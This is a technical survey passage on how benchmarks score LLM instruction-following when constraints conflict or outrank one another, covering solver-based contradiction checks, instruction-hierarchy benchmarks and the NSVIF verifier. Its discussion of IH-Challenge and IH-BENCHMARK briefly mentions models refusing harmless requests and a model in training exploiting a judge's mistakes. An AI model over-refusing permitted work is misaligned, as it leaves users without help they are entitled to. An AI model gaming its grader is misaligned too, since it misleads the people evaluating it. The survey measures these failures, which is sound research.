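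*SatIR* (2026), a system that matches patients to clinical trials, names its formulas for the same reason, to trace a contradiction back to a particular eligibility requirement. It also runs the solver after adding each requirement and rejects a new formula that causes an immediate contradiction. This works well if the likely cause is a bad translation. But a user's instruction may contain a real contradiction, and this procedure would then treat whichever constraint came last as the error.

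The formula for sentence length above is weaker than the original constraint because it only requires an average of at least ten words per sentence. It can still be used to prove a contradiction, since if the weaker formulas can't all be true, the original constraints can't all be met. But the original constraints may conflict even when the formulas don't. For example, if the instruction required 60 words, including "telephone", but banned the letter "e", this program would miss the contradiction because its formulas don't represent letters.

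An output that satisfies all the constraints proves that they are compatible. Ordinary checkers can confirm such an output, but they can't prove a contradiction because they only test the outputs they are given. Even after a million outputs fail, the next one might pass. A task that a strong model can't solve may therefore be contradictory or just hard.

In *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation*, Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025) have a model read requirements for a short text, such as a password or an email address, and either write an example that meets them or declare them contradictory. Python checkers test the example, and an SMT solver tests the claim of contradiction. If the answer is wrong, the model is told which requirements failed and tries again, up to a limit.

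One of their contradictions also depends on three requirements together. An email address must contain exactly one "@", end with a full stop, and have no full stop after the "@". Without the first requirement, "name." would satisfy the other two, because it contains no "@" for a full stop to follow.

The dataset has 340 sets of requirements, 57 of them contradictory. GPT-4o on its own found about half of the contradictory sets, for an F1 score of 63.6%. With both kinds of checker and detailed feedback, it found 93% of them, and its F1 score rose to 94.6%. The second result is close to a best case, because people wrote the checkers for this test.

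Models are better at writing the Python checkers than the SMT formulas. Nearly all the Python checkers gave the right verdict on ten test strings each. For the formulas, the two larger models passed this test more than 75% of the time when translating one requirement at a time, but the smallest passed less than 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues also warn that the model and its checker can make the same mistake, in which case the method confirms a wrong answer.

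Even with formulas written by hand, the solver could not decide within five seconds whether 56 of the 340 sets were satisfiable. People then found that 53 of these were satisfiable and three were contradictory.

### Format constraints as sets of texts

Format constraints are harder to express as arithmetic. Another method from computer science treats each one as a formal language, which is the set of all texts that satisfy it. Two constraints contradict each other if no text belongs to both sets, meaning their intersection is empty.

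Whether a program can answer this depends on the kind of language. A regular language is one that a finite automaton can recognize. A finite automaton reads a text one character at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. "No digits" and "at most five lines" both define regular languages. JSON is not regular because its brackets can be nested to any depth. It belongs to the larger class of context-free languages, which a grammar can describe.

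The intersection of a context-free language and a regular language is context-free, and a program can test whether it is empty in a reasonable time. The intersection of several regular languages is regular, so a program can combine any number of regular constraints and test the result against one grammar. No general method exists for testing whether the intersection of two arbitrary context-free languages is empty.

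*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) applies this test while a model is generating text. The paper's models can fill in the gaps of a text in any order, so the program must check whether an unfinished text can still become valid JSON or C++ code. The set of possible completions is a regular language. If its intersection with the grammar's language is empty, the program rejects the model's latest addition.

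The same test can find contradictions between format constraints. Suppose an answer must be a JSON object and contain no quotation marks. A simplified grammar for JSON objects is:

- Object → `{ }` or `{` Members `}`
- Members → Pair, or Pair `,` Members
- Pair → String `:` Value
- String → `"` Characters `"`

The algorithm works from the bottom up and marks every symbol that can produce a finished text. Without quotation marks, String can't produce anything. Pair needs a String, and Members needs a Pair, so they can't either. But Object has another option, the empty object `{ }`, so the algorithm marks it. Object is the grammar's start symbol, so the intersection isn't empty. The rules used to mark Object also provide an example, `{ }`.

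Now suppose the object must have a "title" field. This removes the first option for Object, so the algorithm can no longer mark Object, and the constraints contradict each other. A table of pairs would probably either allow JSON without quotation marks in both cases or block it in both.

In principle, this method could also handle the three-way conflict. An automaton would have to track the number of words so far (0 to 50), the number of finished sentences (0 to 6) and the number of words in the current sentence (0 to 10, after which it can stop counting). That takes 51 × 7 × 11 states, or nearly 4,000. Combining the automaton with a grammar is difficult because the number of rules can grow with the cube of the number of states. Mündler and colleagues keep this manageable by generating only the rules they need, but a solver is much simpler for counting words.

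Neither method can determine whether a formal tone is compatible with three jokes. Both also depend on how the instruction is translated. If a formula requires integers to be written in digits, the solver will prove that no text can include integers while avoiding digits. That proof will be correct for the formula but not necessarily for the instruction.

### What filtering removes

Most developers who look for contradictions do so to discard them. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to filter out conflicting instructions during training, and Yang and colleagues use one to select the largest set of constraints that don't conflict. Discarding contradictions keeps the strict score meaningful, but the remaining instructions can't show whether a model would notice a conflict, so a model that always mentions conflicts would get the same score as one that never does.

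Filtering also makes a benchmark less varied. With 12 constraints, Vasileva's prompts come from the 2% of combinations that pass every rule, which favors constraints compatible with most others. The average difficulty of the constraints stayed about the same from one constraint to 12, so this selection probably doesn't explain why scores fall. Strict filters also discard instructions that are difficult but possible. For example, Liang and colleagues' model dropped the ten bullet points from the 50-word answer about coding skills.

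Some benchmarks keep contradictory constraints. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) adds them deliberately and uses the rank of each constraint to determine the correct answer. When no constraint outranks another, an evaluator could pair each contradictory instruction with a version changed just enough to be satisfiable. Changing 50 words to 60 resolves the three-way conflict. A good model would write the 60-word response and explain that the 50-word one is impossible. The unsat core identifies the three constraints that the explanation should mention, and the satisfiable version reveals models that object to every instruction.

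## Constraints that outrank one another

A shop requires its chatbot to answer in capital letters. A customer asks for an answer in lower case that mentions refunds and has at most 50 words. No answer can satisfy all four constraints, but if the shop's rules take precedence over the customer's wishes, the chatbot should write in capitals and still follow the customer's other two constraints.

Here are the scores for three 40-word replies that mention refunds, with and without the lower-case constraint:

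| Reply | Average, all four | Strict, all four | Average, lower case removed | Strict, lower case removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 3/4 | 0 | 3/3 | 1 |
| All lower case | 3/4 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Ordinary sentences | 2/4 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

With all four constraints, the right reply and the lower-case one get the same scores. If the customer outranked the shop, the lower-case reply would be correct, but the scores would stay the same.

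The two constraints on case form a conflict group, a set of constraints of which an output can satisfy at most one. The constraint with the highest priority in the group is active, and the others are overridden. Removing the overridden constraint before scoring gives the right reply full marks. The word limit and the mention of refunds stay active although they come from the customer, because they conflict with nothing. (The checker for "refund" has to ignore case, or it would reject the word in capitals.)

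Priority can come from the sender's role or from a level attached to each constraint, both of which determine which constraints to remove. It can also come from how much a constraint matters to the user, which determines how heavily a violation counts.

### Priority from the sender's role

Chat systems label each message with a role. System messages come from the model's provider, developer messages from the company that builds an application, and user messages from the person using it. Tool messages contain material such as search results. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) ranks the roles in that order. It extends a 2024 scheme called the instruction hierarchy, which had no separate level for developers.

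Their rule starts with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and narrows it one role at a time. Let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the highest. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the intersection contains at least one response; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

The shop requires its chatbot to respond in capitals, while the customer asks for a lower-case response of at most 50 words that mentions refunds. No response can satisfy both. Applied literally, the priority rule then discards everything the customer asked for, and a 200-word answer in capitals counts as correct. Guo and colleagues describe the rule as ignoring only the conflicting instructions, which requires applying it to one constraint at a time. The word limit and the requirement to mention refunds then still apply.

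Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, measured whether models follow the ranking of roles. They used six pairs of opposed constraints that code can check:

- English or French
- capitals or lower case
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
- at least ten sentences or fewer than five
- including two keywords or avoiding them
- using the word "like" at least five times or fewer than twice

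They combined each pair with 100 writing tasks and made each constraint in the pair primary in turn, which produced 1,200 prompts. In the basic setup, the system message contains the primary constraint, and the user message contains the task and the secondary constraint.

A response can satisfy only the primary constraint, only the secondary one, or neither, and the shares of these outcomes, R1, R2 and R3, add up to 1. In the conflict over case, a reply in ordinary sentences would count towards R3, so these rates separate two failures that have the same average score in the table above. Geng and colleagues also report a priority adherence ratio, R1 / (R1 + R2), which leaves out responses that satisfy neither constraint. If R1 is 30%, R2 is 20% and R3 is 50%, the ratio is 0.6, although only 30% of the responses are right.

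Some responses commented on the conflict. The researchers had a language model remove these comments before the checkers ran, because a comment containing lowercase letters could have made a correct answer in capitals fail.

The six models, all from 2024, satisfied 74.8% to 90.8% of the constraints when each constraint appeared alone. When constraints conflicted, the models followed the primary one in only 9.6% to 45.8% of responses on average. A model that ignored priority and always wrote in English would be right in half of the prompts about language, because English is the primary constraint in half of them. A preference for certain constraints therefore can't explain rates near 10%. The lowest-scoring model, Qwen2.5-7B, must usually have followed the user message, and in the language conflict it always did.

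An explicit ranking worked better. When the prompt labelled the two constraints and told the model which to follow in a conflict, R1 rose from 47.0% to 75.1% for GPT-4o and from 14.2% to 79.7% for Llama 3.1 70B. This suggests that much of the failure came from not recognizing what the roles implied.

Newer models do much better on conflicts between two roles. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations in *IH-BENCHMARK*. On average, the configurations followed the system message's requirement in 84.6% of conflicts with a user request, and the user's requirement in 69.6% of conflicts with text returned by a tool. GPT-5.4 reached 98.3% on system-user conflicts. The tests differ from those in *Control Illusion*, so the gap between the two sets of results isn't an exact measure of progress.

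### Priority from an explicit level

Roles provide only a few levels, and all the constraints in one message share the same level. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* instead attaches a number to individual instructions. Its benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. In 427 of them, a model writes a short Python program under conflicting style rules. The other 426 add conflicting constraints to agent prompts from AGENTIF. Under the rules in each prompt, the model should follow as many instructions as possible, and level 1 takes priority over level 2 in a conflict. If two conflicting instructions have the same level, the later one takes priority.

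The researchers know which constraints conflict because they built the conflicts themselves. For the coding tasks, they wrote 41 style rules by hand, each with its own checker, and sorted them into 12 groups. Two rules can conflict only if they belong to the same group. For example, one group contains rules that require an MIT license notice, an Apache license notice, or no notice.

A language model wrote the conflicts for the agent prompts. For each of one to four existing constraints in a prompt, it wrote one to four alternatives, so that following any one constraint in the resulting group would violate all the others. It also wrote a check for each alternative, either as code or as a question for a language-model judge. A further pass identified new constraints that conflicted with anything outside their group or made the whole prompt nearly impossible to follow. The model rewrote these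 once, and the researchers dropped any that failed again.

The next step assigns the levels at random. A model therefore can't succeed by always following the last instruction, or the one that sounds most sensible. A program then selects the active constraints in each group. A simple version could look like this, with `conflict` standing for a function that looks up whether two constraints exclude each other:

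```python
def active(group):
    kept = []
    for c in sorted(group, key=lambda c: c.level):
        if not any(conflict(c, k) for k in kept):
            kept.append(c)
    return kept
```

The program works down from the highest priority and keeps each constraint that is compatible with those it has already kept. It must not check a constraint against ones it has rejected. Suppose level 1 requires indenting with spaces, level 2 requires tabs, and level 3 requires exactly two spaces. The level 3 rule conflicts with level 2, but the program has already rejected level 2 because it conflicts with level 1, so the two-space rule should stay active.

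In one coding task, the model has to write a function that computes hexagonal numbers under 12 style rules from four groups. These are the rules from two of the groups:

| Group | Level | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | 1 | MIT notice | active |
| License | 2 | Apache notice | overridden |
| License | 10 | no notice | overridden |
| Variable names | 3 | at least three characters | active |
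| Variable names | 5 | at least five characters | active |
| Variable names | 8 | a single letter | overridden |
| Variable names | 11 | at most two characters | overridden |

Two rules about names are active because a five-character name satisfies both, so these groups of style rules are broader than strict conflict groups. Across all four groups, six rules are active and six are overridden. A perfect answer must fail all six overridden rules, so it would average only 50% over the 12.

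Finally, the checkers run only on the active constraints, and a task passes only if every one of those constraints is met. Coding tasks must also pass unit tests, which check that the program computes the right results.

### Scores on ManyIH-Bench

The best model over all 853 tasks was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.2%. For some newer models, there are scores on the coding tasks only:

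| Model | Unit tests passed | Active style rules followed | Tasks passed (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7% | 67.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.6% | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 91.3% | 57.9% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.5% | 56.7% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.4% | 54.1% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 65.1% | 59.0% |

The newer models write correct programs slightly more often than GPT-5.4, but they follow the style rules less often. GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 5 used a different sampling setting from the others, so small gaps mean little. Still, nothing in the table suggests that this ability improved from one release to the next.

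GPT-5.4's 39.4% is much lower than its 98.3% on conflicts between system and user, partly because the scoring is strict. The overall and coding figures imply that GPT-5.4 passed only about 18% of the agent tasks, which have 12.8 active constraints on average. A model with an independent 87% chance of satisfying each constraint would satisfy all of them in about 17% of such tasks. Most of these constraints don't involve priority, since an average agent task contains only 2.3 conflict groups.

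A separate experiment on the coding tasks better isolates the effect of priority. The researchers made three versions of every task, each with four groups and six active rules. The first had six levels and no conflicts, the second had eight levels and about 3.5 conflicting pairs, and the third had 12 levels and about 9.8 conflicting pairs. Across six models, accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 steps from one version to the next. The total drop from the first version to the third ranged from 6.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 24.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

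The checkers tested the same number of active rules in every version, so longer lists of requirements can't explain the drop. But levels and conflicts increased together, so the experiment doesn't show which caused it. The prompts also grew from 215 to 288 words on average, though that seems too little to matter much.

Reasoning before answering helps a lot. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with reasoning turned off and 60.9% at the high setting.

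The format used for priority levels also affects the results. In an alternative format, a larger number means higher priority, so a rule might have the value 91 instead of level 2. The rules' order of priority stays the same, but GPT-5.4's accuracy on coding tasks fell by 8.4 points and Opus 4.6's by 8.0. Changing the values by up to three, without changing their order, reversed the pass or fail verdict for 3.7% to 17.1% of tasks, depending on the model. Some of those verdicts might have changed anyway if the researchers had run the same prompts twice. The format hardly affected the ranking of the models, with only two of 45 pairs changing places.

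### How reliable the generated checks are

A person reviewed 100 of the checks that the language model had written for the agent prompts and judged 81 faithful to their constraint, 11 unclear and eight incorrect. Of the 19 doubtful checks, seven involved a condition. An agent that calls no tools satisfies a constraint such as "always deliver tool calls using XML tags", but the check typically required at least one call. This leads to false rejections, the opposite of the vacuous pass discussed earlier. Other checks used code to approximate a question of meaning, or tested only part of the constraint. A few required the agent to announce that it would comply.

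*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* concludes from this review that a score of at least about 80% is attainable. But 81% is a rate per check, and a task can contain several generated checks. About three quarters of the constraints in the agent tasks' conflict groups are generated, so if priority levels are assigned at random, about 1.7 of the 2.3 winning constraints per task would have a generated check. A perfect model would pass about 87% of the agent tasks if the eight incorrect checks in every hundred always rejected good answers, and about 70% if all 19 doubtful checks always rejected them.

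Many of the doubtful checks would still judge most responses correctly, and people wrote the checkers for the coding tasks. But the agent tasks also use AGENTIF's original checks, which this review did not cover. The 80% figure is therefore plausible as a rough estimate, though the argument for it is weak. Checker errors could explain some of the failures on agent tasks, but hardly most of them.

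### Finding the active constraints with a solver

Ordinary prompts don't mark which instructions conflict. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to look for conflicts and then the solver Z3 to choose which instructions apply. A parser first splits the messages into separate instructions and gives each an authority level of 0 for the system, 1 for the user, or 2 for tools, documents and earlier conversation. A language model then compares every pair of instructions and marks the contradictory pairs.

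For each instruction i, the solver sets zᵢ to 1 to keep it or 0 to drop it. It may not keep both members of a contradictory pair. Within that limit, it maximizes the total weight of the instructions it keeps:

maximize Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ, where wᵢ = B^(K − A(i)).

K is the depth of the hierarchy and B is a large number. If K = 2, B = 10 and the shop's rule about capitals is in the system message, that rule has a weight of 100 and each of the customer's three constraints has a weight of 10. Keeping the capitals, the word limit and the mention of refunds gives a total weight of 120, while keeping all three of the customer's constraints gives 30. The solver therefore drops only the lower-case constraint.

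The base B has to be large enough that several weaker instructions can't together outweigh a stronger one. With B = 10, if 11 user constraints all conflicted with the system rule about capitals, their combined weight of 110 would exceed its 100. Setting B to at least the total number of instructions prevents this. With 12 instructions and B = 12, the system rule weighs 144 and the 11 user constraints together weigh 132.

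The solver's choice can be only as good as the list of conflicts. The chosen detector, GPT-5-mini, correctly classified 89.5% of a test set of 100 contradictory and 100 compatible pairs. Together with its precision of 90.7%, this implies that it found 88 of the contradictions and wrongly flagged nine of the compatible pairs. Ten instructions form 45 pairs, so at a 9% false-alarm rate, a prompt with ten compatible instructions would produce about four false alarms. Each could lead the solver to drop an instruction that applies, and a checker would then accept outputs that ignore it. If the detector misses a contradiction, the solver may keep both constraints, and then no output can pass.

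Yang and colleagues use the solver mainly to guide the model's answer. They give the model a new prompt with the selected instructions and notes about the rejected ones. For Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy on rules that conflict across several turns from 26.6% to 32.6%, but on single-turn conflicts only from 33.5% to 33.8%. In a test with the messaging tool Slack, accuracy rose from 1.0% to 77.0%, but it reached 80.0% when the model was simply asked to reason step by step.

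The selected instructions could also serve as the list of constraints to check. The list would depend fully on the conflict detector, but not on whether the model followed the new prompt.

### Priority from importance to the user

Some constraints matter more than others even when nothing conflicts. A customer who asks for a refund policy in three sentences would probably prefer the right policy in four sentences to the wrong one in three. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds this into its scoring. It has 1,000 instructions in Chinese, and annotators labelled each constraint as primary or secondary. The average instruction has 4.2 constraints, 1.8 of them primary.

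The priority satisfaction rate (PSR) gives a response 0 if it violates any primary constraint. Otherwise, let A be the share of secondary constraints that the response satisfies. The response then gets

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × A,

and counts as a pass if the score is above 0.8. Zhang and colleagues based this threshold on feedback from users.

Their example asks for an introduction to two language models, with release dates, achievements and sizes. The content is primary. Numbering, a word limit and a sentence limit are secondary. Here are three possible responses:

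| Response | Average score | Strict score | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates one secondary constraint | 3/4 | 0 | 0.83, pass |
| Violates two secondary constraints | 2/4 | 0 | 0.67, fail |
| Violates only the primary constraint | 3/4 | 0 | fail |

The first and third responses have the same average and strict scores, but only the first passes under PSR.

A score above 0.8 requires A to be above 0.6. With one or two secondary constraints, a response must satisfy all of them, so PSR is the same as the strict score. With three to five, it may violate one, so PSR is more lenient. DeepSeek-R1, the best model in the original tests, had an average score of 90.8%, a strict score of 69.9% and a PSR of 78.3%.

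The metric also agrees fairly well with human judgment. On responses from one small model, PSR verdicts from a GPT-4o judge agreed with expert ratings with a kappa of 0.77, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison didn't include the average or strict score, so it doesn't show how much the priority labels improved on those scores.

PSR can partly compensate for a contradiction. Suppose the rule about capitals is primary and the customer's three constraints are secondary. A reply in capitals satisfies two of the three, scores 0.83 and passes, while the lower-case reply fails. But this result depends on the number of other constraints. Without the word limit, the reply in capitals would satisfy only one of two secondary constraints, score 0.75 and fail, so an evaluator still has to remove the overridden constraint before scoring.

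### How graders for ranked constraints are written

Training needs far more conflicts than people can write by hand, and each conflict needs a grader (a program that scores the response). In *IH-Challenge*, a language model writes a task with high-priority instructions and an empty space for a lower-priority message. It also writes a Python grader, a few responses that should pass and a few that should fail. One type of task combines two to six simple constraints, such as requiring the response to be valid JSON, include the word "kiwi" and use only basic characters.

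Automatic checks confirm that the grader is valid Python, and a normalizing step removes harmless differences, such as a code fence around JSON. Guo and colleagues then run each grader on its example responses and keep the task only if the verdicts are right. This catches nearly all mismatches between grader and task, but they note that it can't guarantee a correct grader, so they added a final manual review, which AutoIF lacks.

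During training, another model fills the empty space with a message that conflicts with the instructions above it. The grader already exists by then and can ignore that message, because the correct verdict depends only on the high-priority instructions and everything that could contradict them comes from a lower role. The researchers also left out tasks that require a judgment of meaning, since a model in training might learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

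After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of the tests were graded by language models instead of code, so the model had not merely learned to satisfy Python graders. It did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

In *Beyond Oracle*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2025) also generate a program for each conflict. Each example contains an instruction to follow, another that conflicts with it, and the program, which checks whether the output complied. They screen the examples with unit tests, use a language model to repair faulty ones, and analyze probabilistically how reliable this cleaning is. The "oracle" answers in the title are responses that show the correct behavior. Training can do without them because the program can score whatever the model writes.

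*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder* (2025) uses simple functions in a similar way, for constraints such as a ban on capital letters. It reports gains of about 20% on conflicting instructions after training.

### What priority-aware scores take for granted

All of these methods need a source for their ranking. ManyIH-Bench assigns its levels at random, and its researchers leave that choice to developers in practice. CFBench gets its ranking from annotators. Yang and colleagues exclude contradictions within one authority level as rare, but every conflict in ConInstruct is of this kind.

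Different ways of ranking constraints can also conflict. A shop's preference for capitals may matter little to anyone, while a customer with poor eyesight may urgently need ordinary text. The shop's preference comes first if constraints are ranked by role, but the customer's need comes first if they are ranked by importance to the user. None of these benchmarks tests such a case.

They also treat every conflict as complete, keeping one constraint and dropping the other. Real conflicts are often partial. Suppose a shop forbids its chatbot to discuss competitors' prices, and a customer asks it to compare a laptop with a rival's on weight, screen and price. The right reply compares weight and screen. A program that treats the request as a single constraint will pass a refusal to compare anything if it drops the request, and will fail the right reply if it keeps it. Splitting the request into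 three constraints solves this, since only the one about price conflicts with the shop's rule.

Constraints on quantity are harder to split. If the shop allows at most 100 words and the customer wants about 300, a 95-word answer is closer to what the customer wants than a 15-word one, but both pass once the program has removed the customer's constraint. A checker would have to give longer answers higher scores up to the limit, which a pass-or-fail check can't do.

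Missing a conflict or flagging one that doesn't exist causes further errors. The short program above checks constraints in pairs, so it would miss a conflict among three, such as 50 words, six sentences and ten words per sentence. It would keep all three constraints, and every output would fail. The set rule of Guo and colleagues, applied one constraint at a time, would drop whichever of the three came last, provided a program could tell that no response satisfied them all.

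One of ManyIH-Bench's own examples shows the opposite error, a false acceptance. A prompt tells a chatbot acting as a therapist never to share personal experiences (level 1). Another instruction, on how to share experiences, requires them to be about conflicts at work and forbids any mention of breakups (level 2). The benchmark places these two instructions in one conflict group, although a reply with no personal experiences and no mention of breakups satisfies both. Because the benchmark treats the second instruction as overridden, no checker tests it, and a reply that mentions a breakup passes. That reply should fail, because the same prompt tells the model to follow as many instructions as possible.

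A model can also learn to ignore lower-ranked constraints too readily. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, a response generally passes a conflict test if it preserves the higher-ranked requirement, even when it doesn't complete the task. The benchmark therefore includes 365 tests without a conflict. Average scores on these were 96.6% and 98.3% for its two kinds of task. *IH-Challenge* has tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure. GPT-5-Mini scored 79% on such tasks before training and 100% afterwards.

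Such tests detect a model that refuses too much, but not one that discards a whole message because one part conflicts. ManyIH-Bench comes closer to detecting the second failure, because each agent task has about ten active constraints that belong to no conflict group. For the shop's chatbot, a grader that tests only the rule about capitals would accept a 200-word reply in capitals that never mentions refunds, while a grader that tests all three active constraints would reject it.

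## Translating an instruction into a logical formula over generated checkers

"If the text is about sport, stay under 100 words; otherwise include a table. Always end with a question." Nothing in this instruction conflicts, so there is no overridden constraint to remove. The difficulty is the condition, which determines whether the word limit or the table applies. A logical formula can express this. Let S mean that the text is about sport, W that it has fewer than 100 words, T that it includes a table, and Q that it ends with a question. The instruction then becomes

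(S → W) ∧ (¬S → T) ∧ Q

where → means "if ... then", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

Here are two outputs that end with a question but have no table:

| Output | S | W | T | Q | Formula | Average over W, T and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 words on football | true | true | false | true | true | 2/3 |
| 60 words on cooking | false | true | false | true | false | 2/3 |

The football text follows the instruction and the cooking text doesn't, but both have the same average. A strict score over the three listed constraints would be 0 for both.

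In January 2026, Su and colleagues published NSVIF, a verifier in which a language model writes a formula like this for any instruction. It is a whole-instruction checker, a program that judges the constraints in combination instead of one by one.

### How NSVIF reaches a verdict

NSVIF takes an instruction and an output. A model lists the instruction's constraints, summarizes each in a sentence, and writes their relations as a program for Z3, the logic solver described earlier. The formula can use "and", "or", "not", "if ... then" and "exactly when", which Su and colleagues consider enough to express every composition type in ComplexBench.

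The model then classifies each constraint as code-checkable or semantic. For the word limit, the table and the final question, it writes a Python program. For the topic, it writes a short prompt asking a judge whether the text is about sport. If a program crashes, the model has three attempts by default to repair it, and after that a judge decides whether the text meets the constraint. NSVIF has no equivalent of AutoIF's test cases, so it still accepts the verdict of a program that runs but tests the wrong thing.

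The last step puts the verdicts into the formula. For the football text, the Z3 program could look like this:

```python
from z3 import Bools, Implies, Not, Solver

sport, short, table, question = Bools("sport short table question")
s = Solver()

# the instruction
s.add(Implies(sport, short))
s.add(Implies(Not(sport), table))
s.add(question)

# the verdicts on the football text
s.add(sport == True, short == True, table == False, question == True)

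print(s.check())
```

This prints `sat`, so the output follows the instruction. For the cooking text, the first verdict changes to `sport == False` and the program prints `unsat`.

NSVIF also returns an explanation that names the violated constraints and includes the checker's code or the judge's reasoning. When an instruction has a condition, the explanation has to identify the part of the formula that failed, not just list every false verdict, because a false verdict isn't always a violation. Both texts lack a table, for example, but only the cooking text needed one.

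NSVIF's explanations of why an output failed seem to help with revision. Su and colleagues took nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow and asked it to revise its outputs. With the explanations, all nine outputs passed in fewer than five rounds. With feedback only that the output had failed, three of the nine still hadn't passed after 15 rounds.

### A problem in the solver prompt

The paper's appendix includes the prompt for generating the final Z3 program. The prompt requires the program to set every variable to true and then add the real verdicts. For the football text, the program would contain both `table == True` and `table == False`. No values can satisfy both, so Z3 returns `unsat` regardless of the formula, and a correct output fails because it lacks a table it didn't need.

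A cooking text with a table would fail too, because the program would require it to be about sport. Taken literally, the prompt turns every formula into a plain And over all the variables. Leaving out the extra lines fixes this, since the formula already specifies what has to be true.

A model could fail to follow this part of the prompt, and the paper doesn't report how often that happens. But the appendix also includes a Z3 program written by a simplified version of NSVIF, whose prompt has the same rule, and that program does set every variable to true first. Setting them to true does no harm there because the instruction joins its constraints only with And.

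### Results on VIFBench

Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on their own benchmark, VIFBench. It has 820 cases, each with an instruction for an English writing task, an output, and a label for whether the output follows the instruction. In 391 cases it does, and in 429 it doesn't. The instructions contain two to ten constraints. The paper lists eight code-checkable types, including required keywords, a title, and an even or odd number of words. The two semantic types are tone and topic. (The list omits a limit on the total number of words, which appears in all the instructions with two to four constraints.)

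These are the results with GPT-4.1:

| Verifier | F1 | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 69.1% | 347 | 2 |
| Judge with an optimized prompt | 67.1% | 41 | 173 |
| Judge that simulates a debate | 78.9% | 117 | 60 |
| Formula without separate checkers | 84.0% | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF | 94.8% | 23 | 18 |

The plain judge accepted 81% of the bad outputs. Its F1 score understates this weakness, because a verifier that accepted everything would score 64.6%. NSVIF accepted about 5% of the bad outputs and rejected about 5% of the good ones. It also did well with Qwen3-Max (94.8%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (93.2%).

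In the fourth row, a single prompt has the model write the formula and supply the verdicts itself. Su and colleagues attribute this version's advantage over the judges to the solver's formal reasoning. That seems doubtful, because the benchmark's instructions are plain lists of constraints, so the formula only has to require that every constraint pass. The advantage may come from making the model name each constraint and give it a verdict. The model also sometimes writes its own code in this version, as in the appendix's Z3 program, which searches for keywords and titles. A fairer test of the solver would replace it with Python's `all` function and keep everything else the same.

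The full system's 41 errors had few causes. All 23 false acceptances were the cases mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4.1 altered the output while copying it for a checker. NSVIF's prompt makes this mistake more likely because it instructs the model to write a self-contained script that includes the whole output. The script could load the original text from a file instead.

Of the 18 false rejections, 12 came from wrong judgments of semantic constraints. In four others, NSVIF couldn't produce a working checker, and the judge that replaced it was wrong. One came from a constraint the model invented, and one from another altered copy.

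NSVIF is expensive to run. With GPT-4.1, it used about 159,000 input tokens per case, compared with about 1,000 for the plain judge.

NSVIF also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, its F1 score was 37.3%, far below the plain judge's 66.6%. The small model found all the constraints in 734 of the 820 instructions, but in 508 of them it misclassified at least one constraint. It often treated the topic as something code could check, for example by testing whether the text contained the word "education". NSVIF then rejected about three quarters of the good outputs.

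However, F1 exaggerates the judge's advantage here because it rewards accepting almost everything. NSVIF gave a larger share of correct verdicts with this model too, at 60.4% against the judge's 54.1%, though neither result is good enough to be useful.

### What VIFBench leaves untested

Su and colleagues report results by the number of constraints but not by the type of relation between them. The results show no clear trend between two and ten constraints. They write in the main text that the benchmark varies these relations, but the appendix describes only joining the constraints one after another under the heading "Please write a piece of text considering all these constraints", and every instruction printed there combines its constraints with And. VIFBench therefore gives no evidence that NSVIF can handle a condition, a choice or a sequence. The problem in the solver prompt could easily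 have gone unnoticed for the same reason.

How the researchers made the bad outputs also favors NSVIF. They removed one code-checkable constraint from an instruction, had GPT-4.1 respond to the rest, and used Python programs to confirm that the response violated the full instruction. For tone and topic, they inspected only a tenth of the outputs. Most of the bad outputs therefore contain an error that code can find, and probably few have the wrong tone or topic. This would explain why semantic judgments caused most of the false rejections but none of the false acceptances. It also means the benchmark would rarely reveal a judge's tendency to accept texts in the wrong tone.

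The instructions also state scope unusually clearly. The word limits, for example, exempt titles and define a title as a line starting with "#". Su and colleagues added these notes to avoid confusing the verifiers. Even so, GPT-4o sometimes missed the exemption and wrote a checker that counted the wrong lines. Such errors are probably more common with ordinary instructions, which rarely specify what a word limit covers.

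### What the solver adds

Su and colleagues argue that the formula lets NSVIF reason about constraints together as well as individually. This is true in a limited sense. The formula records that the table matters only when the text isn't about sport, which a list can't do. But once every constraint has a verdict, the solver has nothing left to search for. One line of Python would give the same result:

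```python
(short if sport else table) and question
```

The solver also can't detect that two constraints contradict each other. For the email that must have exactly five sentences and at least ten, NSVIF's formula contains one variable for each requirement. Unlike the earlier Z3 example, the formula doesn't include the sentence count, so Z3 treats the two variables as unrelated and allows both to be true.

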